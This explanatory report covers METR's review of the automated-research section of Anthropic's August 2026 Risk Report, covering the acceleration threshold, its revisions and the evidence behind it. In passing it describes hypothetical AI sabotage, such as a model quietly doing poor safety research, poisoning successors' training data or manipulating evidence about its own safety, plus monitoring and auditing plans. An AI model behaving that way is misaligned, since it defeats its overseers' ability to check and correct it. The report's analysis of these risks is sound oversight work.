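# METR's review of what Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report says about automated research

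## What did METR review, and what did it conclude?

On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published a review of one section of the August 2026 Risk Report by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had on 15 July 2026 was low. But METR thought it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's acceleration threshold, an early warning that the company ties to AI doubling the pace of its own progress. Anthropic had written in the report that they had not crossed it.

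*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) covers the report's section on research and development that AI systems do with little human work, above all research on AI itself. METR agreed that the models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's warning line for the speed of AI research. It did not find that they had crossed it. The two conclusions are compatible because an early warning should come while the danger is still small. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, also quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

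### The company and its evaluator

Anthropic, based in San Francisco, trains large AI models, sells access to them and uses them heavily in its own work. Its staff get new models before customers do, and some models never go on sale, so its product launches give an outdated picture of the company's pace. When METR's review appeared, Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public in what Chan and Huamani reported could be the biggest initial offering ever.

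METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is based in Berkeley, California, and has tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for years. Its stated purpose is to learn whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. An agent here is a model that carries out tasks on a computer rather than only answering questions. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but the companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, including for its own research and engineering.

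METR is independent in that Anthropic does not pay it, but it relies on Anthropic for access. Anthropic invited METR to do this study, and while it was under way, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that named METR as a suitable outside evaluator to place inside AI companies. A critic could cite this as a reason to doubt METR's independence. But for now the alternative is mostly to rely on what the companies say. As Chan and Huamani point out, nearly everything the public knows about the risks of these systems comes from the firms that build them.

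Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its board, may also ask for an external review of a Risk Report. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted at the time that it had not done so for the August report, and wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it should at least do so for the next one.

### What a Risk Report is

A Risk Report is Anthropic's periodic assessment of the catastrophic risk from all of its models taken together. The company writes it under its published Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets capability thresholds and the safeguards planned for each. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was the first, and the company said then that it expected to produce one every three to six months. In these documents, Anthropic uses "catastrophic" only for the most severe harms that advanced AI might do, such as threats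 to human existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model it releases, describing what the model can do and how it behaves. Unlike system cards, the Risk Report also covers models that Anthropic runs only internally. It weighs safeguards along with abilities, so a very capable model could still get a low risk rating if the protections around it were good enough. For each danger, Anthropic estimates how much risk its own systems add to what other developers already pose, and how much risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. The first estimate could stay small if every developer were reckless, which is presumably why Anthropic also gives the second.

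The February report had four risk categories. The first was known chemical and biological weapons, which individuals or small groups might produce with a model's help. The second was novel chemical and biological weapons, which would take better-resourced teams and could do far more damage. The third was sabotage, in which a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with the organisation's work or decisions. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) calls the corresponding section "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". A misaligned model is one that pursues ends its makers did not intend. The fourth category was automated research.

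Mowshowitz found it odd that the core categories did not include cyberattacks. He understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought that in practice Anthropic needed to deal with them anyway.

In February, automated research had the lowest of the four risk ratings, "very low". Sabotage and known weapons were both rated "very low but not negligible", and novel weapons "low" with substantial uncertainty. By August, the rating for automated research had risen to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity-focused commentary written the day after publication, misses this change and says the rating stayed at "low", though it notes that Anthropic had become less sure of it.

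### Why faster research could be a catastrophe

Anthropic says that the benefits of automated research could be enormous, but it also treats such research as a catastrophic risk. Both the hopes and the concern start from the same effect. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, progress in a technical field can speed up sharply, and whatever the field produces arrives sooner, including weapons and instruments of power.

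If people stay in control of the systems, whoever owns them benefits from the speed-up. Anthropic warns that this could upset the balance of power between and within nations. A government that completed a decade of military research in a year or two could do most things without its rivals' consent. A company or faction with a similar lead could do the same inside a country, and the checks that normally restrain such groups depend on nobody getting so far ahead so quickly.

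If the AI systems doing the research have dangerous goals of their own, they could cause harm without any person intending it. In that case, the automated-research category depends on the misalignment category. The sabotage section of Anthropic's February report examined several routes to disaster, including a model that quietly does poor work on safety research and a model that poisons the training data of future models. Both kinds of sabotage get easier as AI systems do more of the research and people check less of it.

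Anthropic takes a particular interest in AI research because, unlike better batteries, better AI can speed up the research that produced it. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. Chan and Huamani quote Amodei's definition, "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", and a warning from the same essay that, left unchecked, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. Similarly, METR worried most that the acceleration could start to compound.

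None of this requires AI systems to do all of the research themselves. If research moves twice as fast, a year's progress takes six months, whether AI systems work alone or human scientists use very good tools. In both cases, the people who design safeguards and write laws have half as much time. In its spring review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research before the August report, and the test in that report concerns the pace of progress.

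### The models

The February report focused on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic judged that it could do many kinds of tasks that take a human specialist hours, though not always reliably, and that it was far from able to fully automate research and development.

Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), it was the first model that could automatically find severe software vulnerabilities in large numbers. In August, Anthropic still treated it as a bigger jump than what came afterwards.

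METR next tested Claude Mythos 5, before the model's release. In a summary dated 9 June, METR (2026) described running the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved. It also occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR did not have enough hard tasks to measure the upper limit of the model's abilities. Drawing also on background information and a little extra evidence from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 was a roughly on-trend advance and probably could not "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks".

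That is some reassurance about the most extreme scenario but little about the threshold, because a model that cannot work alone on a project for a month may still save a team of researchers a lot of time every day.

The August report also disclosed two successors to Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2, that Anthropic had kept in-house. Anthropic's staff used Model 2, the stronger one, heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. The company rated it a "noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many tasks relevant to internal use". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not intend to release the model but was not broadly slowing its development work. Model 2 is a difficult case for the question of automated research because Anthropic used it mainly for its own development work,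 quite possibly including work on the model's successor.

Anthropic's August rating and METR's verdict on it both apply to Mythos 5 and Model 2, the most important of the July models. The verdict does not cover Model 3 or Model 4, which are later.

### The order of events

METR's study began just before the August report came out. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had access from 12 August to 29 October, about eleven weeks.

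| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic publishes its first Risk Report and rates the risk from automated research "very low" |
| 8 May | METR publishes its review of that section: it agrees with the rating and finds the evidence inadequate |
| 9 June | METR publishes its summary of tests on Mythos 5 |
| 15 July | Cut-off date for the second Risk Report |
| 12 August | METR's access to Anthropic's internal data begins |
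| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the second Risk Report, 186 pages long |
| 12 September | Amodei calls on the industry to slow the pace of improvement |
| 20 October | METR publishes a review of the report's misalignment section |
| 29 October | METR's access ends |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the automated-research section, with a longer study of Anthropic's pace in October |

METR gave its verdict in November, sixteen weeks after the July cut-off. It was judging a past state of affairs, as its wording ("at the time") reflects. The delay matters more here than in most audits because the dispute is about how fast the models are changing. If METR's suspicion was right, the models progressed about as much in those sixteen weeks as they used to in thirty-two.

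METR's two documents of 5 November are easy to confuse, and much of the attention went to the longer one, the companion assessment *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). There METR estimated that by autumn Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI. The review covers a narrower question, whether Anthropic had described its own position correctly as of July. A doubling by October does not prove a doubling by July, but it does make it harder to be confident that the July models were well short of one.

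METR did the review as part of the same investigation, so it had far more to go on than the published text. It read a private version of the Risk Report, saw a large amount of other non-public data and interviewed employees. It had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's records by the time it differed from the company over automated research. METR's review of the misalignment section, two weeks earlier, was smaller. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called the result "relatively lightweight".

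## What does Anthropic's acceleration threshold say?

Under Anthropic's RSP, its models cross the threshold for automated research if they could replace the company's whole research staff or if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. The second condition is the acceleration threshold, which METR thought the July models had plausibly crossed. The condition's wording leaves a lot to judgement, and Anthropic changed it twice between February and July.

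### The text in force in July

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date of the August Risk Report. Its central table lists dangerous capabilities and, for each one, what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The row on automated research covers AI systems that can fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself.

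For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. It gives three reasons: AI systems are probably strongest in this field, it is easier to assess than the others, and faster AI research could by itself very quickly bring about every other danger in the table.

The first condition requires Anthropic to determine that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The models don't need to have replaced anyone. But a model that could do everything except the work of the most senior researchers would not qualify, even if Anthropic relied on it heavily.

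The second condition is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic divides into a part about speed and a part about cause. To meet the speed part, Anthropic must "observe or expect" that AI capabilities as a whole are improving at double the rate they would without significant help from AI. Anthropic uses two such rates, and the pace must be double both. The first is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing much to the research. The second is the fastest rate it has seen over an extended period before AI contributed much. A footnote defines "extended" as at least three model generations, so the second rate can't be based on one unusually good model.

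A doubling meets the threshold only if it is plausibly "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering". More staff, more computing power and general gains in productivity don't count. The cause must also be one that "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" if the trend continues.

Anthropic introduces the condition by saying that the reasons for the acceleration "likely" relate to automation, but the detailed version requires only that this be plausible. Someone who saw a 30% chance that AI had caused a doubling might call that plausible but not likely. The detailed version presumably takes precedence. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether it means the progress of its own models or of AI in general. METR can publish its opinion that the models plausibly crossed the threshold, but under the policy nothing happens until Anthropic determines that they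 did.

The second condition will probably be met first, since it doesn't require AI to do all of the research. The opposite order is possible, for instance if models could replace the staff but a shortage of computing power held back progress.

### What counts as double

Progress has doubled in pace, by Anthropic's definition, when AI improves as much in one year as it would have in two years at the baseline rate. The company illustrates this with what it calls effective scale-up, which combines growth in computing power with gains in how efficiently developers use it. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and efficiency triples as well. The effective scale-up is then 3 × 3, or ninefold. Two such years give 9 × 9, so a developer moving at double pace achieves an 81-fold scale-up in a single year. (It is tempting to double the nine and get eighteen, but each year's gains multiply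 the last year's.)

Anthropic adds that this is different from doubling what researchers get done, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. If engineers wrote twice as much code but their experiments still had to wait for the same chips, the models might improve only slightly faster. So AI could make a company's staff several times as productive and still leave the company well short of the threshold.

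### An early warning of what?

Mowshowitz quotes the August report, in which Anthropic says it is most worried about "a transition to super-exponential progress in AI capability". Progress is super-exponential when the multiple by which AI improves each year keeps growing, in this case because each generation of AI speeds up the work on the next. Anthropic has in mind an effective scale-up of roughly a thousandfold to ten-billionfold within one year. It calls the doubling a "potential early warning" of this, and says it would not be evidence that the danger had already arrived.

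The margin between 81 and the danger range of a thousand to ten billion looks smaller when measured in years of ordinary progress. At ninefold a year, an 81-fold scale-up is two years' worth of progress, a thousandfold one is a little over three, and a ten-billionfold one is about ten and a half. So if the warning comes at twice the baseline pace, the danger range starts at only about 3.1 times the baseline. The ninefold figure is just Anthropic's illustration, and a slower baseline would leave more room. At fourfold a year, the danger range would start at about five times the baseline pace.

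How early the warning comes therefore depends on how quickly the pace keeps rising after it doubles. If the pace doubled once and stayed there, the world would get a steady 81-fold scale-up every year. This is why Anthropic cares about what caused the doubling. A company that doubles its pace by buying more chips has to buy still more to speed up again, but if AI caused the doubling, recursive self-improvement could keep raising the pace without anyone deciding to spend more.

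An early warning should also require less proof than a finding of harm. A false alarm would make Anthropic spend some money and effort on safeguards it plans to build anyway, while a late alarm could leave it without those safeguards when they are needed. Anthropic therefore has reason to declare a doubling when one looks plausible, rather than wait for certainty. It partly allows for this already, since it can act on a doubling that it only expects. It also writes that it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards, but it had not done so in version 3.4.

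### How the wording changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher or by causing a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". In March 2025, the company split these criteria into separate levels.

On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced on its page of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but admitted that being confident of this was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and stopped using the entry-level researcher as a yardstick. In April it brought back the idea of replacing staff, but set the bar at its entire research staff.

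Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), dated 24 February, defined the threshold in one sentence. A model would cross it when Anthropic determined that it was able to pack "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. This test was vague, but it did specify the baseline years.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) followed on 2 April and introduced the two conditions. Readers had pointed out that the February sentence could mean doubling either the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic explained that it meant the progress. On the same page, Anthropic said that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it describes the April revision of the threshold as involving "some substantive changes" to better reflect what it had intended.

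The changelog is more accurate. In April Anthropic replaced the dates with the rate of progress it would expect without significant contributions from AI. Outsiders can at least try to measure how fast AI improved between 2018 and 2024, but the new rate is hypothetical and can only be estimated. Anthropic is in a much better position than anyone else to make that estimate.

In the July revision, version 3.4, Anthropic also added the second comparison, with the fastest extended progress it had seen before AI contributed much. It replaced the requirement that the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration with one that this "seems likely".

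Anthropic says in the changelog that it decided not to count cases where AI progress is steady or slowing overall, but still much faster than it would have been without AI tools. It reasoned that if other factors were slowing research down as fast as AI was speeding it up, they might continue to do so, and progress would carry on at the same rate instead of taking off. The threshold is meant to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", which Anthropic concedes has "proven difficult to operationalize".

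The argument is reasonable, but whatever is slowing progress might be temporary. Suppose AI was doing a growing share of the research while a chip shortage held Anthropic back. Progress would look unremarkable until the chips arrived, and then it could jump. The April wording might have triggered a warning in that case, but the July wording probably would not, unless Anthropic saw the jump coming.

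Both of the July changes make the threshold harder to cross. The pace must now be at least double each of two rates, so the higher rate determines the threshold. Adding the second rate can therefore raise the threshold or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it.

Mowshowitz found the new wording on AI research acceptable, though harder to parse, and objects instead to the practice of revising thresholds as models get close to them. Mowshowitz expects that if a leading developer's model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. Companies were originally supposed to agree in advance on what they would do if a particular event happened. A company in a hurry to release a model can find reasons why the event doesn't count. Mowshowitz would like companies to honour their thresholds even then, and to make some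 real sacrifices to do so.

Mowshowitz thinks companies should sometimes be able to relax their rules, because otherwise they would be afraid to write strict ones. But he says the bar for changing a rule should be much higher than it is now, especially when the change responds to something that is about to happen. He also expects that a company would act if a model was obviously dangerous but had not technically crossed the line, and he thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions have looked good so far.

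When it became hard to rule out that its models had reached the entry-level threshold, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February rather than rely on a doubtful "no". It had already promised such a report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The July revision looks less good. Anthropic's reason for it may be sincere, but the company raised the threshold one week before the cut-off date of a report in which it had to say whether its models had met it.

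### Choosing a baseline

Whether the pace of progress has doubled can depend on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose there were an index of AI capability on which equal steps stood for equal amounts of progress. Doubling the pace would then mean gaining twice as many points a year. The table shows four cases, with invented numbers in points per year, and whether each would meet the condition's speed requirement.

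| Case | Fastest past pace without much AI help | Expected pace now without much AI help | Actual pace now | Double in version 3.1? | Double in version 3.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain doubling | 10 | 10 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Higher baseline | 12 | 12 | 20 | No | No |
| Extra computing power adds 4 points | 10 | 14 | 20 | No | No |
| Progress would have slowed without AI | 10 | 5 | 10 | Yes | No |

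In the first case the pace has exactly doubled. In the second the models are improving just as fast, but the baseline is 12 points instead of 10, so the speed-up is 1.67 times and the pace would have to reach 24 points to count as double. Two analysts could agree about the current pace and disagree about whether the threshold had been met because they had picked different years as the baseline.

In the third case, four of the ten points gained over the old pace came from extra computing power and six from AI. If the extra computing power would have been there anyway, progress without AI would now be 14 points a year. The actual pace of 20 points is only 1.43 times that, so the models have not crossed the threshold.

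But Anthropic may not mean the comparison to work this way. The part about cause lists computing power among the things other than AI that might explain a doubling. There would be no need to rule it out there if the part about speed had already subtracted its effect, which suggests that the baseline is the old pace of 10. In that case the pace has doubled, and the remaining question is whether the doubling is "substantially attributable" to AI when AI accounts for six of the ten points of increase. Most people would probably say yes, so the same facts give opposite answers under two reasonable readings of the sentence.

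The August report's wording fits the historical reading better. SiliconANGLE quotes the report's shorthand for the threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". The baseline is therefore the pace before AI sped up progress, with no adjustment for the chips Anthropic has bought since.

The historical reading leaves open which years to use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement) reports that METR's companion assessment compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. That period overlaps by only ten months with the 2018–2024 baseline that Anthropic named in February. If AI was already speeding up research somewhat during 2025, METR's baseline is too high for Anthropic's purpose, and the speed-up over a world without AI help is larger than the one METR measured.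 If part of the recent gain came from extra computing power, that would instead make METR's measurement overstate the speed-up from AI.

### What Anthropic planned to have ready

The table in the RSP pairs the threshold with a list of things that Anthropic plans to do:

- Fund and complete "moonshot" research projects on security, looking for unusual ways to protect its systems against the best-resourced attackers in the world.
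- Keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems, and for training that conflicts with the company's published principles for its models. Anthropic calls this "eyes on everything".
- Assess its models systematically for signs of misalignment, partly by studying their internal workings, and have people try to defeat the auditing methods to see how well they hold up.
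- Get its own testers to the point where they are better at finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards, than all the participants in its public bounty programme put together.
- Publish the status and main findings of all this in its Risk Reports, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

According to the August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Anthropic plans to complete the first four items on the list by the time its models reach the threshold. If METR's suspicion was right, those items were already due in July. The list has stayed the same since February, through both revisions of the threshold. Mowshowitz doubts that completing the whole list would be enough.

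Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go further. They say a developer at this point should be able to argue strongly that neither a team backed by a leading state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also argue that its models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. AI systems might by then be producing much of the evidence about their own safety, so Anthropic wants developers to consider whether the systems have manipulated it. But the company says it can't commit to meeting these standards alone.

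Crossing the threshold would have two other effects. First, if Anthropic removed so much from the public version of a Risk Report covering the models that readers could not judge its conclusions, it would have to get an outside review of the report. Second, Anthropic would have to delay development in two situations. If it had clear evidence that no competitor was close to a similar model, it would delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make that argument, it would delay as needed until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs. In the more likely situation, where several rivals are close behind and some are careless, Anthropic could choose to pause, but the policy would not require it to.

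## What did Anthropic claim in August 2026, and on what evidence?

In August Anthropic argued, with less confidence than before, that the risk from automated research was "low" and that its models had not reached the acceleration threshold. Its argument comes down to four claims:

- Automated research could lead to a catastrophe if AI became able to do nearly everything that people do to advance an important field, or if AI research began to speed itself up more and more.
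- Anthropic's models could not yet replace its research staff.
- AI was making Anthropic's own AI research significantly faster, but not twice as fast.
- AI was speeding up research in other fields much less.

Anthropic wrote fairly little about how the catastrophe would happen. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, it says its staff "do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" and that impacts of this size are "at least plausible" once AI can automate nearly all research in key fields. Mowshowitz found this too weak, since automation on that scale would certainly transform the world, for better or worse. He also wanted Anthropic to detail what it fears might happen once AI starts building AI, partly because that affects which safeguards make sense. Without that explanation, the low rating rests almost entirely on the claim that the models were not yet capable enough.

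### Replacing the research staff

Anthropic concluded that its models could not replace all its research scientists and engineers, and that senior researchers were especially hard to replace. But Claude was already doing tasks that used to take up much of the engineers' time.

According to Mowshowitz, substantial numbers of engineers were starting to say that models could completely replace junior employees within several months. The engineers also described the models' failures, which seemed to Mowshowitz no worse than what a manager would expect from a junior employee.

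The engineers' opinions are some evidence, because they used the models in their daily work. But they were making a forecast, and people who have just watched a model finish a long job in minutes may forget how much time they spent correcting the last one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says Anthropic had also relied on staff opinion in February, when it surveyed 16 people.

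Replacing only the junior employees would not have met the RSP's condition, which covers the whole research staff. If the engineers were right, though, the important question was how long AI would take to progress from junior to senior work. A person needs years to do that, while Anthropic had brought out Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Model 2 within about three months.

### CoBench

Anthropic also had an internal test, CoBench, which measures whether a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved. In an invented example, staff might notice that a model in training has suddenly got worse at arithmetic, and the root cause might be a batch of corrupted data. The score is the share of problems for which the model correctly identifies the cause that staff found.

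Anthropic left out the tasks that Mythos Preview could already do reliably, keeping only problems that Mythos Preview couldn't diagnose or got right only some of the time. On these, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%.

Because of the filter, the scores understate how many of the staff's problems the models could diagnose. Suppose that Anthropic had started with 300 problems and removed 100 that Mythos Preview did reliably. If Model 2 could do those 100 as well, its 62.8% on the other 200 would mean that it could diagnose about 226 of the 300, or 75%. (These numbers of problems are invented. A larger share of easy problems would raise the figure further.)

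The filter also puts Mythos Preview at a disadvantage because it removes the tasks that model was good at, which might explain some of Model 2's eight-point lead over it. But the filter can't explain why Mythos 5, the newer model, scored 4.5 points lower than Mythos Preview. That difference may be due to chance, since with 200 tasks each score would have a margin of error of about seven points in either direction. The 12.5-point gap between Mythos 5 and Model 2 is harder to attribute to chance.

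Anthropic set a mark of 85% on this test. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks a model with that score could fully substitute for its research staff. The mark therefore has no direct bearing on the acceleration threshold. A model that scored 70% could be far from replacing the staff and still save them enough time to double the pace of progress.

Model 2 scored 62.8%, 22.2 points short of the 85% mark. Mowshowitz accepted that this was far from the mark but called the score "remarkably high". Two more gains as large as the one from Mythos 5 to Model 2 would take a model past 85%, though the last problems on a test are often the hardest.

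A model that scored 85% might still not be able to replace the staff, because diagnosis is only part of a researcher's job. Researchers also decide which problems are worth working on, think of new methods and notice when a line of research is failing. CoBench also contains only problems that the staff solved, so it can't show how a model would do on problems they couldn't solve. A low score is therefore better evidence that a model can't replace the staff than a high score is that it can. In August, Anthropic used a score of 62.8% as evidence that its model couldn't replace the staff, and the score supports that conclusion reasonably well.

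### How fast the models were improving

For the acceleration threshold, Anthropic measured how fast its models were improving, partly with the AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, which allows comparison between models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic plotted its models' scores over time, extended the trend line from earlier models and checked whether the new ones were above it.

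According to Mowshowitz, the Opus models were on the extended trend line, while Mythos reached a score that the old trend would have produced several months later. Model 2 scored 1.5 points higher than Mythos, or about one more month of progress at the usual rate.

A model can get several months ahead of a trend through a single jump, after which progress continues at the old rate, or through a lasting increase in pace. If Anthropic's pace had doubled in, say, November 2025, it would have made ten months' worth of progress by April 2026, and its newest model would have been five months ahead of the trend. So the position of Mythos Preview alone could not rule out a doubling.

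The next result seems to fit a single jump better than a doubled pace. METR published its results on Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Model 2 was in use by 15 July. In those five weeks, the old trend would have added a little under two points, and a doubled pace about three and a half. Model 2 gained 1.5 points, which is close to the old trend. This is weak evidence, since it covers only two models over a short period, and the dates don't show when Anthropic finished training either model.

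Mowshowitz also suspected that the AECI underrated Model 2, which was well ahead of its predecessors on CoBench. He guessed that Anthropic had deliberately not given the model a wide range of general skills, since it needed the model only for internal work. If so, a broad index would miss some of the improvement in the skills that matter most for speeding up AI research. But the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole, so Anthropic had good reason to use a broad index.

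### Why Anthropic did not credit the jump to AI

Anthropic believed that AI had not caused the jump at Mythos Preview, so it didn't count the jump as a sign of AI-driven acceleration.

The timing gives this some support. Anthropic's staff developed Mythos Preview before they could use it, with help from weaker models. The strongest of these was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had judged in February to be far from able to fully automate research. If AI had caused the jump, a model of that level would have had to do it.

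AI's contribution to this kind of work is hard to separate from people's. A person may have had the idea behind a better model, while AI systems wrote the code for the experiments that led to it. Without AI, that idea might have come months later. To say how much AI contributed, Anthropic has to estimate how long its staff would have taken without it, because nobody did the same project without AI.

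### Significantly faster, but not twice as fast

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code that went into its production systems, and that AI was making its research significantly faster. But the company didn't believe that AI had doubled its research speed.

AI can write most of a company's code without doubling the pace of its research, because the rest of the work still takes as long. Suppose that writing code takes half the time of a research project, and that AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 55% as long, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even if writing the code took no time, the project would only go twice as fast. To get beyond that, AI also has to shorten the other half, for example by choosing better experiments so that staff need to run fewer.

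The share of code is therefore a poor guide to the speed-up. It shows that staff used Claude heavily, but it's compatible with a speed-up factor of 1.2 or 3. Anthropic based its claim more on the AECI trend and its own judgement.

The private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", matches the central estimate but doesn't show how close it was to two. An expected doubling also counts under the RSP, and a company with an estimate just below two and better models coming might well expect one.

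Mowshowitz had trouble believing the public version because he could not reconcile his own experience of AI progress with a graph that appeared to show little speedup from AI. Anthropic thought AI had sped up progress somewhat. If AI was making research faster while the models kept improving at the old rate, something else must have been slowing research down. Mowshowitz considered that progress might be getting harder, but said this "feels like a stretch".

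Anthropic had also described the trend differently two months earlier, writing in its June essay *When AI builds itself* that the rate at which AI models improve was accelerating. It based this on the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete on their own, which had been doubling roughly every seven months and was now doubling roughly every four, or about 1.75 times as fast.

This figure is also below two, so it doesn't contradict the August report. It measures AI models in general and doesn't separate the contribution of AI from that of extra computing power. But it makes it harder to accept that a nearly straight line on the AECI fully described the pace of progress. Anthropic could describe progress as roughly steady or as almost twice as fast as before, depending on which measure it chose.

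### Saturated tests

Anthropic attributed its lower confidence mainly to problems with its tests. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" because its best internal benchmarks were struggling to keep up with the models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company's best task-based tests had saturated.

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it can no longer distinguish between them. If every student in a class gets full marks on an exam, the teacher knows they have all mastered the material it covers, but not which of them could manage a harder course.

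This is a particular problem for a company trying to show that its models can't do something. If a model fails at tasks much easier than a researcher's job, it's fairly safe to say that it couldn't do the job. Once it passes all of them, the company can no longer make that argument. The model may still be unable to do the job, because test tasks are usually shorter and more clearly defined than real research, but the test can no longer show whether it is.

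According to METR, most of Anthropic's tests of how well models work on their own had already saturated by February. METR itself ran short of hard tasks when it tested Mythos 5 in June. By August the models were better still, and Anthropic had to depend more on CoBench, the AECI and the opinions of its staff.

CoBench had not saturated, partly because Anthropic had removed the tasks that were too easy for Mythos Preview. Anthropic could do this again for each new model, but it may run out of hard problems, and scores on a changing set of problems are difficult to compare over time. The AECI is also vulnerable to saturation because it is built from benchmark results. If the newest models get nearly full marks on most of the benchmarks, their AECI scores depend on the few that remain difficult.

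Anthropic was right to lower its confidence, but it may not have lowered it enough. The estimate in its private report was so close to two that even a small error could mean the true figure was on the other side of two. Anthropic could reasonably have written that it didn't know whether the pace had doubled.

### Other fields

The RSP's test covers only AI research, but Anthropic also looked at whether its models were speeding up other technologies that could upset the balance of power. It considered robotics, biotechnology, energy, semiconductors, weapons development, neurotechnology and nanotechnology. Mowshowitz sums up the findings as mostly "too early", though less so than ever before.

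Anthropic's estimate for robotics came from one person, who thought AI was making research about 10% faster. Mowshowitz presumed that this did not include using AI to operate the robots. In biotechnology, the estimates were that language models did not yet have much effect on development time, because physical work was the main bottleneck and people in the field had not yet redesigned their workflows around AI. Another bottlenecked project was a general-purpose computer chip that could stably convert biological information into digital form, which an interviewee expected to be three to five years away.

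One interview is very weak evidence about a whole field. A roboticist at a university may not know what a well-funded company is doing with the same models, and the most worrying weapons research is secret. People can also misjudge how much time a tool saves them. If someone else had given the robotics estimate, it might have been 2% or 40%.

The argument from physical bottlenecks is stronger than the interviews because it doesn't depend on who was interviewed. AI can suggest a hundred experiments in a minute, but cells still have to grow and machines have to be built. AI research has fewer such delays because most of it happens on computers, although researchers also have to wait for chips.

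Mowshowitz was not very worried about this part of the report. He expected other fields to lag behind AI research, except perhaps narrow ones such as mathematics, and pointed out that progress there would not easily feed back into itself the way better AI does. But he thought people working in biotechnology were probably underestimating what was coming. The evidence is thin, but the conclusion is plausible, and only a very large error would change the rating. Even a doubling in the pace of robotics research would require a speedup ten times as large as the interviewee thought.

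### Progress on the safeguards

The risk also depended on how well Anthropic could protect and supervise its models. In August the company reported some progress on the four safeguards it planned to have ready by the threshold. Mowshowitz called the progress marginal and thought Anthropic was "not that close" to finishing.

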